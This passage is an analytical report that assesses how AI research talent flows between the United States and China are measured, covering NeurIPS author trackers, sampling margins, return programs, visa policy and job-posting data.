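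The wording of the articles is evidence against this, however. Sheehan and Zhuang write of researchers at Chinese and American "institutions", which sounds like counting by headquarters, and in that case a switch should have lowered the American figure. There was also some general recoding, since China's origin share for 2022 went from 47% in MacroPolo's edition to an implied 46% in version 3.0. Revisions of that size are ordinary. MacroPolo reported in 2020 that 53% of the 2019 researchers worked outside their country of origin, and the comparison in its next edition implies 55%. The four-point change in the American share is larger, and the headquarters explanation for it remains a guess.

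The choice between the rows affects the American trend much more than the Chinese one. The American share fell by 12 points from 2022 to 2025 if it started at 46%, but by 8 points if it started at 42%. The 12-point figure is safer because both shares used to calculate it come from the same publication.

### How large the errors are

For a simple random sample of n people, the usual margin of error on a share p is

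margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

In 2019, 29% of the 675 researchers sampled originated in China. The margin of sampling error is 3.4 points, so the true figure was probably between about 26% and 32%. The rise to 47% in 2022 was far too large to be chance.

The formula assumes that the analyst drew people one by one. *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021) describes the 2019 group as the authors of a random selection of papers, and The Economist, which followed MacroPolo's method, also drew papers. Coauthors tend to come from the same laboratory and often from the same country, so four authors of one paper provide less information than four strangers would. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the margin by

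√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the average number of sampled people per paper and ρ measures how alike coauthors are, from 0 for no more alike than strangers to 1 for identical. With four authors to a paper and ρ at 0.5, both of them assumptions, the margin on the 29% grows from 3.4 points to 5.4. On the same assumption about ρ, the margin on The Economist's 37% grows from 1.5 points to about 3, because its papers have between six and seven authors each.

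Sampling papers also favors people who write many of them. An author with five papers at the conference is about five times as likely to enter the sample as an author with one. The Economist's figures suggest that the 5,823 papers listed about 38,000 author names, while Carnegie counted 25,677 people, so repeat authors are common.

Version 3.0 has a different weakness, which is that its sample was not random. The formula would give a margin of under one point, but it doesn't apply to such a sample. Stan (2026), in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*, explains that the data came from OpenReview, the website where researchers submit papers to NeurIPS and enter their own career histories. The team traced the 40% of authors whose histories ran from first degree to current employer. The other 60% may differ from them.

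A modest difference in how many authors have complete histories could explain the gap between the two counts without an error in either. If 44% of the authors in China had complete histories and only 38% of those elsewhere did, Version 3.0 would report 41% even with a true share of 37%, as The Economist estimated. Part of the change since 2022 could also come from the new selection method, since the previous edition used a random sample. But hardly all of it could, because The Economist found a large Chinese rise by searching for the authors' backgrounds itself.

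### Who is home-educated

The published shares yield a figure that the headlines leave out, which is how much of each country's research workforce took its first degree there:

home-educated share = origin share × retention rate ÷ workplace share.

In 2025, about 97% of the conference authors working in China had taken their first degree there. This estimate multiplies the share of all authors with a Chinese first degree (57%) by the share of that group working in China (69%), then divides by the share of all authors working in China (41%, unrounded in the calculation). The same calculation for the United States (13% × 89% ÷ 34%) gives about a third. Similarly, in The Economist's sample, about 35% of authors at American institutions had an American first degree, and about the same share had a Chinese one.

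China also depended on its own graduates in earlier years. The same calculation gives 97% for 2022 and well over 90% for 2019. Researchers both educated and working in China rose from 26% of the sample in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Two changes contributed about equally to this increase: a larger share of the sample was educated in China, and a larger share of those graduates worked there. Either change alone would have raised the figure to 32%.

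The arithmetic also explains two findings in version 3.0 that seem to conflict. More Chinese researchers are staying in China, yet the share of America's researchers with a first degree from China rose by four points. Chinese-origin researchers working outside China fell slightly, from about 20% of the sample to about 18%. The total American share fell much faster, so Chinese-origin researchers now make up more of it.

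The two countries therefore face different risks to their future strength. American strength depends on other countries' graduates continuing to come and stay. MacroPolo calculated in 2020 that if every researcher of Chinese origin in America had to leave and went home, the United States would lose 29% of its top-tier researchers and China would more than double its number. China has little to lose from foreigners leaving, but it also gains very little from graduates who grew up elsewhere, who make up most of the world's total.

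### A stock mistaken for a flow

Version 3.0's net American gain of 2,145 researchers and net Chinese loss of 1,729 are differences between stocks. Dividing them by the exact sample size of 10,280 confirms this, because the results, +20.9% and −16.8%, match within rounding the gaps between each country's workplace and origin shares.

These figures are also not national totals, because their size depends on how many authors the team traced. The team traced 40%, so the same calculation for the whole conference would give an American gain of more than 5,000. A team that traced only 1,000 people would have reported a gain of about 200.

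The tracker also reports a ratio of 30 to 1 between the United States and China, which the Carnegie Endowment presents as a balance of talent flows. According to its note on the 2022 figure, the ratio compares Chinese-origin researchers in the United States with US-origin researchers in China. Both numbers are stocks, which count the researchers present at one time rather than those who moved during a period. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a New York Times story, added to the confusion with its summary line, which said that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in America in 2025, "only one in China made the opposite journey". A reader would naturally take that to mean moves made in one year, but many of the 30 may have arrived as students a decade earlier.

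The ratio depends on a very small number of people of American origin in China. If 35% of the American-based authors in version 3.0 have Chinese first degrees, as in The Economist's sample, there are about 1,230 of them, and a ratio of 30 to 1 implies around 40 people of American origin in China. Some of those 40 are probably Chinese citizens who took a bachelor's degree in America and went home. The 2022 ratio was 46 to 1, from a much smaller sample. At a ratio like that, a sample of 1,000 would include only three or four such people in China, and one more would lower the ratio by about ten points. The reported narrowing from 46 to 30 may therefore be due to chance alone.

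Measuring a flow requires observing each person at two known dates. Movement measured this way is much slower than the headline suggests. Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, and six years later ten had moved to Chinese institutions.

### Whether these are the right people

Even a perfect count of NeurIPS authors would measure a much larger group than the teams that build frontier models. In an update of Zegart and Johnston's study, the Hoover Institution (2026) counted 356 authors on DeepSeek's seven main papers, or about one for every 72 authors at NeurIPS 2025. The Economist examined 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one Chinese degree, less than half the share it found among NeurIPS authors at American institutions. The comparison is rough because the GPT-5 list includes marketing and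 design staff, but it is a reason to doubt that conference authors are representative of a frontier team. Frontier teams also appear to differ from one another. On a leaked list of the first researchers at Meta's "superintelligence lab", half were described as coming from China.

Secrecy probably lowers the American count. The Economist notes that leading American researchers increasingly work in closed laboratories, while China's practice of releasing models openly may encourage its researchers to publish. The largest employer in the tracker was Google in 2022 and Peking University in 2025. Google may have lost first place because universities submitted more papers or because it let its staff publish less, and a count of papers cannot show which.

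The Chinese lead among the 25,677 authors is roughly 1,600 people. If American laboratories had that many equally able researchers who no longer submit to NeurIPS, and China had none, the lead would disappear. Scher estimates that frontier companies employ thousands of technical staff, so the missing group could easily be that large. Such omissions could also inflate China's retention rate. Version 3.0 includes about 5,900 researchers of Chinese origin, about 4,070 of whom work in China. If another 500 like them had joined closed American laboratories and stopped publishing, the true retention rate would be 64% rather than 69%.

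Promotion incentives may raise the Chinese count. The Economist points out that scientists at Chinese institutions often need papers at leading conferences to win promotion. A Chinese researcher may therefore submit work that an equally good American wouldn't. But *Global AI Talent Flows* criticized the 2019 edition, arguing that conference papers probably miss a great deal of first-rate work at Chinese technology companies, especially on making systems run at scale. The only Chinese employers on that edition's list of leading institutions were Tsinghua and Peking universities.

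Which country leads also depends on how selective the count is. In 2018 about 25% of ordinary NeurIPS authors were Chinese-born, but only 10 of the 113 whose papers were chosen for talks were, and all ten worked at American institutions or were about to. In 2022 MacroPolo found that far more of the top 2% of researchers still worked in the United States than in any other country. Broader counts favor China. The data firm Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网, a ratio of more than three to one, compared with 1.2 to one in the NeurIPS count. Students make up 47% of the Chinese group and about 30% of the Western one, so the broader count measures future strength more than present strength.

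Sheehan and Zhuang call a first degree only a rough proxy for country of origin. *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* notes that a researcher born in China who studied in America would count as American unless the person's high school was known. Later editions nonetheless describe everyone who works outside their country of first degree as an immigrant or foreign national. That includes a Chinese citizen with a first degree from Berkeley who now teaches in Shanghai.

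Some of this criticism has come from China. 虎嗅网's commentary *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* ("Has Chinese AI Really Overtaken America's?", 2026) discussed two widely shared online charts. One showed where NeurIPS papers' first authors worked, and the other that 47% of top researchers had Chinese first degrees. The commentator accepted both trends as real but rejected the popular conclusion that China was now ahead in AI as a whole, because the second chart concerns where people studied and neither covers chips, capital or products.

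The trackers' makers have answers to much of this. MacroPolo conceded early on that NeurIPS was "just one conference" and said other measures, such as citations and contests, should supplement it. The Carnegie Endowment defends the choice on three grounds: using one conference throughout allows like-for-like comparisons, its authors are the people most likely to advance the technology, and no other continuous record of elite AI researchers goes back six years. The argument from consistency is the strongest. If American companies had always published half of their good work, the shares would be wrong each year but the trend would be right. This holds only while the bias stays constant, though, and American laboratories have become more secretive in the same years that the Chinese share rose. The argument about who advances the technology is weaker, because several thousand good authors can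 enter the sample even if none of them has worked on a frontier model. The six-year record is a real advantage for studying change.

That continuity could also end. During a dispute over the conference, The Wire China reported that a member of the NeurIPS 2026 organizing committee had written on a Chinese social network, "We cannot always tie our destiny to rules formulated by others." If many Chinese researchers moved to other venues, the next edition would show a fall in Chinese talent that had not happened.

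The counts are most useful for judging whether a country has a broad enough base of trained researchers to keep producing AI work for the next decade. China plainly does by every count, and none of the biases above is large enough to explain why the share of authors working there rose from 11% to around 40% in six years.

### The other "Version 3.0"

Anyone who searches for the tracker may find a different version 3.0. When MacroPolo closed, its archive address carried the notice "no new work will be published henceforth on this site". The same address now shows *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labeled "Version 3.0", with new figures. According to this page, 11% of China-educated researchers work in China, down from 16% in 2019, and 72% work in the United States.

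Carnegie puts the retention rate at 69% and The Economist puts it at 68%. The page's starting figure is also wrong, since MacroPolo's own figure for 2019 was 34%. Anyone relying on the page would get both the level and the direction of the trend wrong, and would conclude that China trains researchers for America and keeps fewer of them every year.

The page's figures are also inconsistent. It lists 9,087 accepted papers from three conferences and says it identified all their authors, but it counts only 4,622 people, about one for every two papers. NeurIPS 2025 had more than four authors for each paper. The heading refers to data from 2025 conferences, but the findings describe the 4,622 as authors at NeurIPS 2024. The tracker page puts the share educated in China at 38%, while the site's home page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, puts it at 47%, the figure MacroPolo published for 2022. *AI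 Research Talent Data*, on the same site, mentions more than 15,000 researchers without naming anyone who traced them.

According to its home page, the site is an independent research platform whose work governments and universities have cited. Its familiar address and version number make it easy to mistake for the successor to MacroPolo's tracker, but the actual successor is the Carnegie edition by Ma and Yang. The site's figures also conflict with MacroPolo's. If 38% of researchers originated in China and 11% of those worked there, researchers educated and working in China would be about 4% of the field, but MacroPolo had already found about 10% in 2019.

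## Migration and return programs

Data on movement can distinguish returnees from people who never left, and can also reveal a change long before the totals do. About 3,000 authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference probably had Chinese first degrees and worked at American institutions, while roughly 10,500 authors worked in China. If moves from the first group to China doubled from 50 a year to 100, the Chinese total after a year would be only half a percent higher than otherwise. The doubling would be important, but a conference count could not detect such a small difference in the total.

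### One hundred careers

Few people have measured such moves directly. Sheehan and Zhuang did so for the 100 researchers of Chinese origin in the 2019 tracker who were then at US institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at US institutions, ten worked for Chinese companies or universities, and three were at institutions in other countries.

With a sample of 100, the 95% interval around that 87% runs from about 79% to 92%. Sheehan and Zhuang compare the result with a historical rate of around 90% for Chinese researchers who came to America for doctorates, and conclude that America has kept its appeal. But *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, 2026) puts the rate for more recent science and engineering doctorates at roughly 83%. Both figures lie inside the interval, so the follow-up cannot show whether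 AI researchers are staying at the old rate or the newer, lower one. The ten departures work out to about 1.7% a year, which matches the 50 moves a year assumed above for 3,000 people.

The design also leaves out everyone who was not in the United States in 2019. This excludes students who stayed in China for their doctorates, researchers who went home before 2019, and those who arrived after 2019 and have since left. Sheehan and Zhuang acknowledge the first gap and think a growing share of talented Chinese researchers never come to America, though they describe the data on this as limited. Some of the 100 had also probably been in America for many years, and a professor with tenure and children at school is less likely to move than a new graduate. The 87% may therefore overstate how many new graduates stay.

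According to Index.vn's *China's AI talent returns from the United States*, the Financial Times reported that the share of Tsinghua engineering students applying for American doctorates fell from 50% to 20% after the pandemic. If that is right, it is a very early sign that fewer Chinese researchers may come to the United States, because someone who applies for a doctorate this year is unlikely to run a laboratory before the 2030s. The figure covers only one university, though, and many applicants never enroll.

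The same Financial Times report said that headhunters helped move more than 30 AI researchers from the United States to China in twelve months. AI Directory's *China draws AI researchers back from Silicon Valley* gives the previous year's figure as a low single-digit number, which Index.vn changed to "a few percent". Thirty is a lot compared with an expected 50, but headhunters may be handling moves that researchers used to arrange themselves.

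### Other counts of movement

Other counts are much more dramatic. The Economist looked at Chinese AI researchers with foreign graduate degrees. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions summarizes a working paper by Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang and colleagues on scientists who publish in elite journals. The Hoover Institution tracked DeepSeek's authors. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* covers arrivals in the United States.

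| Count | Whom it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheehan and Zhuang | 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019 | 10 at Chinese institutions by 2025 |
| The Economist | Chinese AI researchers with foreign graduate degrees | 12% back in China in 2019, 28% in 2025 |
| Stanford Center on China’s Economy and Institutions | Ethnically Chinese scientists in elite journals | 31 returnees in 2004, 1,409 in 2022 |
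| Hoover Institution | DeepSeek authors with careers in more than one country | 70.3% ended up in China |
| Stanford HAI | AI researchers and developers moving to the US | Down 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year |

The first two rows can both be accurate, though they seem to conflict. If 12% of the foreign-trained group were in China in 2019 and a tenth of the other 88% moved back over the next six years, about 21% would be in China by 2025. The remaining seven points could be new graduates who went home straight after their degrees and people who had studied outside the United States. Sheehan and Zhuang followed neither group. On this reading, established researchers in America are leaving slowly, while a growing share of new graduates never settle there.

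The working paper's 45-fold rise is partly an artifact of how it counts returnees. Its records begin in 2003, so a scientist could count as a returnee in 2004 only if they had published from a foreign institution in 2003 or 2004. For 2022, the researchers could look for a foreign affiliation in almost two decades of papers. They also identify Chinese scientists by their names, so a professor born in California who takes a job in Shanghai can count as returning. Return has almost certainly grown a great deal, but by less than 45-fold. The journals cover chemistry, physics, the life sciences and general science, so the figures are not specific to AI.

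Hoover's 70.3% figure mostly reflects whom it studied. People who write papers for a Chinese company usually work in China, so most of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors would be expected to end up there. The same problem affects the finding that time spent in America did not predict who returned, and the group with five or more years there had only 13 people. Sheehan and Zhuang chose their researchers by where they started, so their much lower figure is the better estimate of how many people leave.

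The AI Index figures imply an oddly abrupt fall in arrivals, with about half of the decline since 2017 coming in the last year. If arrivals in 2017 were 100, they are now 11, and an 80% drop in the last year puts them at 55 the year before. American visa policy changed sharply, which could explain the drop, but slow updates to career records would produce the same pattern, because the latest arrivals are the last to appear. The measure also leaves out departures. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* describes a chart that includes them, which shows that the net flow of top AI talent to the United States has fallen since late 2022 and that departures now roughly match arrivals.

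### How return programs work

China has launched more than 200 programs to recruit scientists from around the world, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*. The best known, Thousand Talents, began in 2008 and has a youth branch for scientists under 40 who work abroad. Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* reports that recruits receive a generous income subsidy and a start-up grant to build a research group in China.

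For early-career researchers, having their own research group may matter more than pay. The South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) includes Jiang Jianfeng, a chip scientist who left MIT for Peking University. He became a doctoral supervisor 18 months after finishing his doctorate, a step that takes most academics eight to ten years.

Thousand Talents published the names of its recruits, so researchers could study them. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor called Qiming, under the industry ministry, does not publish names. Qiming probably matters more for AI today, but outsiders know less about it. Its recruits work in fields including sensitive ones such as semiconductors, and Reuters described typical signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and subsidies for buying a home.

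These schemes mostly bring back Chinese scientists. Physics World notes that very few non-Chinese scientists have used the youth branch. In October 2025 China introduced the K visa for young foreigners in science and technology, who do not need a Chinese employer to sponsor them. Cuan's *China steps up efforts to import tech workers* explains that the K visa supplements an older R visa for foreign professionals. The K visa gives permission to enter but no grant or salary, so its success depends on whether people want to go.

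### What the youth branch achieved

*Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023), published in *Science*, is the best evaluation of any of these programs. It covers the youth branch's first four cohorts, from 2011 to 2013, and uses two comparison groups for two questions.

The program appealed mainly to scientists who did not yet have their own laboratories, according to a comparison of 399 who accepted awards with 73 who turned them down. Those who accepted were good scientists. More than half had doctorates from the world's top 100 science and engineering programs, and they had published 2.39 papers a year before returning, compared with 2.93 for those who refused. The two groups differed more in their jobs and funding. Of those who refused, 89% already had faculty posts abroad, compared with 14% of those who accepted,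 and their annual research grants averaged $30,365, compared with $4,439.

Shi and colleagues matched each recruit with scientists of similar education and early performance who had stayed in academia abroad. After returning, the recruits published 27% more papers than their matches and 2.4 times as many papers as last author, the place that these fields usually give to the head of the laboratory. The last-author ratio fell to 1.4 after the researchers controlled for funding and team size, so most of the extra output seems to have come from money and staff.

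CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* uses the first comparison to argue that America's loss is less clear-cut than people tend to assume. But those recruits went home more than a decade ago, and the people returning now may be better. In Ru and colleagues' data, the relative return rate of stronger Chinese scientists in America, compared with weaker ones, rose by about three percentage points between 2003 and 2022. Chemistry accounts for almost all of that shift. Chemists who returned later outperformed similar colleagues who stayed in America, while life scientists who returned fell behind theirs. The headline of Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) fits chemistry much better than the other fields. It is unknown whether AI resembles chemistry in this respect.

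The same working paper offers the best evidence that simply counting returnees understates their contribution. It follows scientists in China who already had coauthors abroad, so that the general benefit of foreign contacts does not distort the result. After a scientist's first joint paper with a returnee, their citation-based quality score rose by about 8% in the same year and by about 15% three years on. An additional returnee at a typical institution was also associated with a gain of roughly 17% among local scientists who had never worked with a returnee.

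That last result is a little suspicious, because the effect on people who never worked with a returnee is at least as large as the effect on those who did. One would expect this pattern if returnees choose institutions that are already improving. The gain among coauthors is more convincing. If returnees in AI bring similar gains to their coauthors, they are worth tracking separately, because a laboratory with ten of them should improve faster than one of the same size with none.

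### From a budget to an effect

Reports on return programs often give the size of the grants and leave readers to infer the effect. That inference holds only if the money attracts people who would not otherwise have come, and if those people are good enough to make a difference and work on something relevant.

Nobody has established how many recruits returned because of a program. If a program pays 100 returnees and 80 of them would have gone home anyway, it has added 20 people, although its annual report will list 100. Shi and colleagues' comparisons do not settle this, because comparing recruits with scientists who refused offers shows only whom the program failed to attract, and comparing them with matched scientists shows only what the recruits did later. A better test would compare how many applicants who narrowly won an award went to China with how many of those who narrowly missed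 one did. This would require the lists of rejected applicants.

On the second point, some evidence suggests that the programs' money and staff made returnees more productive. The gains came in chemistry and the life sciences, where research needs expensive equipment and large teams. AI researchers might gain less, because the nearest equivalent in AI is a large supply of chips, which an individual start-up grant may not buy.

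A large budget can also be a sign of weakness. The United States became the main destination for foreign AI researchers without anything like Thousand Talents, and a government whose researchers return on their own has less reason to pay them to come back. Spending therefore tends to be high both where a program is working and where a country is struggling to attract people. It shows that a government cares about the problem, but it is weak evidence of how many researchers have moved and even weaker evidence of how strong the country's AI is.

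### Foreigners as a test

Migration is also hard to interpret because researchers may move to get away from one country rather than because another attracts them. Sheehan and Zhuang list many reasons to leave America that are unrelated to the quality of Chinese AI, including visa delays and indictments of Chinese researchers that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. A rise in returns is weak evidence that China's AI industry is booming if hostility from the American government would raise returns about as much.

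The arrival of foreign researchers would be better evidence of what China's laboratories have to offer than the return of Chinese ones. A Chinese researcher may go home for family, language or a quieter life, but an Indian or a Korean with no ties to China has few such reasons to move there. In October 2026 the New York Times reported, in an article that The Straits Times carried, that China had spent two years courting international scientists with the new visa and lucrative grants. According to IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), the Carnegie tracker suggests that these efforts have had limited success, while the United States still draws people from China, India and South Korea.

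However, the tracker cannot yet show whether the new K visa is working, because researchers submitted their 2025 papers five months before the visa existed. IANS reports that experts see a similar delay in the American figures. Many of the researchers in the data decided to go to America years ago, so the figures may not yet show the effects of recent US visa restrictions and research cuts. The same allowance for delay should apply to both countries. The tracker does support the view that foreigners have generally been reluctant to work in China since before either policy began.

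Individual cases suggest the opposite. Omar Yaghi, a non-Chinese winner of the 2025 Nobel Prize in chemistry, joined Tsinghua in 2026 to lead an AI-driven research center. Ling Haibin, an AI scientist, left Stony Brook University in New York for Westlake University in Hangzhou. Both were on a South China Morning Post list of ten people, but the newspaper says it chose them because their stories resonated with readers, so the list doesn't show how common such moves are.

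### American visa policy

The United States has made entry harder. RIETI's *China in Transition*, from a Japanese research institute, says that visas for graduate students and researchers in science and engineering are getting shorter, that refusals are more frequent, and that new applications for the H-1B, the main work visa for skilled foreigners, now carry a $100,000 fee. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that the government has also begun revoking Chinese students' visas. In a report carried by Egypt Independent, the Princeton sociologist Yu Xie said that Chinese universities see the changes as "a gift from Trump".

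These measures should affect future strength much more than present strength. A frontier company that pays researchers millions of dollars can easily afford the H-1B fee. RIETI expects startups, universities and research institutions to suffer most, and many of the companies' later recruits train at universities. The best-known laboratories could therefore keep hiring whomever they want for several years while the supply of new researchers shrinks.

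*The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), a digest of a report by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, quotes an analyst named Li who similarly thinks elite researchers and founders may still be able to cross borders while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile. Li says "what stops moving is the tacit layer", meaning unwritten know-how.

Student numbers are a better early signal of talent migration than counts of conference authors. Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, notes that Chinese enrollment in American higher education peaked at 372,000 in 2019. Simon sees the competition as one between systems and argues that America's advantage lies in its ability to attract, keep and make good use of people from everywhere. If that is correct, the number of students arriving each year measures America's current ability to attract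 talent more directly than the number already there.

### Other countries

Movement matters even more to smaller countries, where a few employers can change the totals. In Singapore, People Matters' *China’s AI talent hunt turns Singapore campuses into recruitment battlegrounds* (2026) reports that Huawei, Alibaba, ByteDance and Trip.com have stepped up hiring at the two leading universities. This could be a sign of growth in China or of a shortage there. TechRepublic's *China’s AI Talent Shortage Drives Big Pay Offers in Singapore* favors the shortage explanation and cites a McKinsey projection that China could be short of four million AI workers by 2030. That projection covers a far broader group than researchers, so China could have this shortage and still have a surplus of good conference authors.

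South Korea keeps most of the researchers it educates, but it also remains one of the main foreign sources of researchers for the United States. ThePrint, citing the AI Index, reports 2025 net flows of −16.9 for India, the largest outflow of any country covered, and −2.4 for Germany. Yet the AI Index describes India as changing from an exporter of talent into a net absorber. The two are consistent if India's outflow is shrinking, but a figure for one year cannot show whether it is.

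Evidence on the Gulf is thin. Tech.co reports a prediction that the Gulf states and major European players will gain as America's attraction fades, but gives no numbers. A Gulf state that imports most of its researchers could gain strength quickly and lose it just as quickly if they left, so how long researchers stay may be the most useful talent measure for such a country.

### Averages and exceptional people

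National strength in AI may depend on a handful of people, too few to show up in the averages discussed so far. When Meta announced its superintelligence laboratory in 2025, it named 11 researchers. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that all of them were immigrants and seven were born in China. Meta thought those seven important enough to build a laboratory around.

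Of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who went to Chinese institutions, two founded companies, two took leading roles at large AI-focused technology firms and five became professors at top universities. Of the 87 who stayed in America, three founded companies. A difference this large in the share of founders would arise by chance about one time in twelve, so it is suggestive at best. It is in some tension with the evidence that return programs attract second-tier researchers, unless those who return to start companies are a different group from those who return for a grant.

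One of the two founders was Yang Zhilin, who earned a bachelor's degree at Tsinghua in 2015 and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, Yang returned in 2023 to found Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 came close to the frontier three years later. A good indicator should have drawn attention to Yang.

A national return rate would not have done so. Sheehan and Zhuang counted ten returnees and would have counted nine without Yang, a difference far smaller than their margin of error. Evidence on average quality would have been misleading. An analyst in 2023 who had read Shi and colleagues would have expected returnees to rank below those who stayed abroad, and would have had good reason to pay them less attention.

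The rate can still be defended as a measure of how many chances a country gets. If a share p of returnees go on to found a laboratory near the frontier, and n people return, then the chance of at least one such founder is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose each returnee has a 1% chance of becoming such a founder. The chance of getting at least one within a year is 39% with 50 returnees a year and 63% with 100. Over five years, the chances rise to 92% and 99%, so even a country with a modest flow will very probably get one. Doubling the flow barely changes that forecast, though it might change how many such founders the country gets. Nobody knows the actual probability, and one success among ten people is no basis for estimating it.

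A stronger defense is that calculating a return rate properly requires tracing individuals, and the analyst can keep their names. Yang was in the 2019 sample and had been the lead author of widely cited papers written with some of the field's most influential researchers. An analyst who had looked each year for returnees with similar records, and then for those among them who started companies, would have had Yang on a short list in 2023. The list would have included false alarms, but reading about a few dozen people a year is not much work.

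This was harder than it looks in hindsight. The 2019 tracker sampled only some of the conference's authors, so Yang was included partly by luck, and many well-cited researchers start companies that fail. Individual cases can also support either side. Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?* (2026) discusses Yang alongside Hong Wang and Yu Deng, 2026 Fields Medalists who began their education in China and built their careers in the West.

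A list of returnees would also have missed people who never left China, including more than half of the DeepSeek authors with known affiliations. Of the 31 people who appear on all seven of DeepSeek's main papers, at least ten have worked only in China. The Hoover Institution finds that the 80 authors with some American affiliation are the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations, compared with a median of 681 for all the authors. The real gap is probably smaller, because a few famous coauthors can raise an average much more than a median.

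## Job postings

A laboratory must advertise many of its jobs before filling them, so postings can show its plans earlier than career records can. Postings also cover jobs that go to people who never left the country, whom a list of returnees misses.

### From advertisements to national shares

The main international dataset comes from Lightcast, an American labor-market data company that supplies Stanford HAI's AI Index. According to Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*, programs copy advertisements from job boards and company websites. Advertisements from frequently checked sites enter the data within 36 hours. Employers often advertise one job in several places, so Lightcast treats postings within 60 days of each other as duplicates if their job titles, companies and locations match. It discards up to 80% of the postings it collects. Software then tags each remaining posting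 with about 13 skills, using the surrounding words to decide, for example, whether "AWS" means Amazon Web Services or the American Welding Society.

The national figure is then

AI share = postings with at least one AI skill ÷ all postings.

Measuring AI postings as a share of all postings allows comparisons between large and small countries, but the share can rise without any extra demand for AI workers. If 200,000 of 10 million postings list AI skills, the share is 2%. If employers then cut other postings and the total falls to 8 million, the share rises to 2.5%.

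LinkedIn and Indeed also publish international figures. LinkedIn measures hiring among its members and compares growth in AI hiring with growth in overall hiring. Indeed searches the postings on its own site for AI terms. Poleg's *AI job postings by country* charts Indeed's figures to July 2026, and Canada leads the selected countries.

Stanford HAI publishes the Lightcast and LinkedIn figures for 2025 in the same chapter.

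| Place | AI share of postings (Lightcast) | Growth in AI hiring relative to all hiring (LinkedIn) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 4.7% | +7.8% |
| Hong Kong | 3.5% | +9.9% |
| Luxembourg | 3.4% | +15.6% |
| Spain | 3.3% | +4.7% |
| Sweden | 2.8% | −11.6% |
| United States | 2.6% | +9.0% |
| United Kingdom | 1.9% | +6.9% |
| Germany | 1.1% | +7.8% |
| Croatia | 0.4% | +27.8% |

The table shows little relationship between a country's share of AI job postings and the relative growth of its AI hiring. Sweden had a higher share of AI postings than the United States, yet its AI hiring lagged behind its wider job market. Croatia had the lowest share in the Lightcast charts but the second-fastest relative growth in AI hiring.

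Comparing years across editions is also risky. Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report 2025* (2025) put the American share at 1.8% for 2024, so the 2.6% for 2025 looks like a rise of about two-fifths. Some of that rise may come from changes in the definition. Lightcast added 24 AI skills to its list, including a new group for AI agents, according to its *The Stanford AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The company relabels its whole archive every month, so analysts should take both years from the same edition.

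European rankings deserve particular caution. In January 2026 Lightcast added new national sources and estimated that these and related changes altered its count of new postings in 2025 by 40% for Belgium, 30% for the Netherlands and 20% for Germany and Spain, but only 3% for the United Kingdom. The OECD paper *How well do online job postings match national sources* compared Lightcast's data with official vacancy statistics in four English-speaking countries. The match was considerably better across regions than across occupations or industries, which is a problem for measuring AI hiring because that depends on getting the occupations right.

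### Chinese job sites

Neither set of figures in the AI Index covers mainland China. The Asia-Pacific chart of job postings in Indeed Hiring Lab's *Hiring Lab Chartbook Global Labor Market Workforce Trends* (2026) covers only Australia, Hong Kong, New Zealand and Singapore. Analysts of China must therefore use domestic sites such as BOSS Zhipin, Liepin, Zhaopin and Maimai, which differ in their customers and definitions.

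Zhaopin, Liepin and Maimai give widely different figures for the growth in AI vacancies in 2026. 凤凰网's *智联：上半年AI行业招聘企业数同比增24.8% 职位数同比增10.6%* (2026) reports that Zhaopin found a 10.6% rise in AI industry vacancies in the first half of the year. 凤凰网 also reported that Liepin put the rise in new vacancies at 21%. National Business Daily reported that Maimai counted AI vacancies across what it calls the new economy and found a rise of 789% from January to July.

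Much of the difference probably comes from what each site counts. Zhaopin counts every job in the AI industry, and mechanical engineers make up 6.8% of the vacancies, more than the 6.1% for AI engineers. Maimai counts AI jobs in a much wider set of companies. Of those jobs, 61% involve building applications and only about a quarter are for the underlying technology.

That does not fully explain the gap. Maimai had 8.9 times as many AI postings as a year earlier, so its postings for underlying technology alone were about 2.2 times its total AI postings the year before. Postings for such jobs must therefore have at least doubled on Maimai, while Liepin's postings for algorithm engineers rose only 13%. Either the two sites serve very different employers or Maimai now applies the AI label more freely.

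A report by Liepin and Tsinghua University found that basic algorithms and models fell from about 50% of demand for AI skills in 2022 to 20%, according to 智东西's *AI智能体人才需求增速40%，中高层人才需求集中爆发！猎聘、清华联手发AI报告* (2026). The number of such jobs could still have risen, if total demand grew more than 2.5-fold over the period.

### Reading a single advertisement

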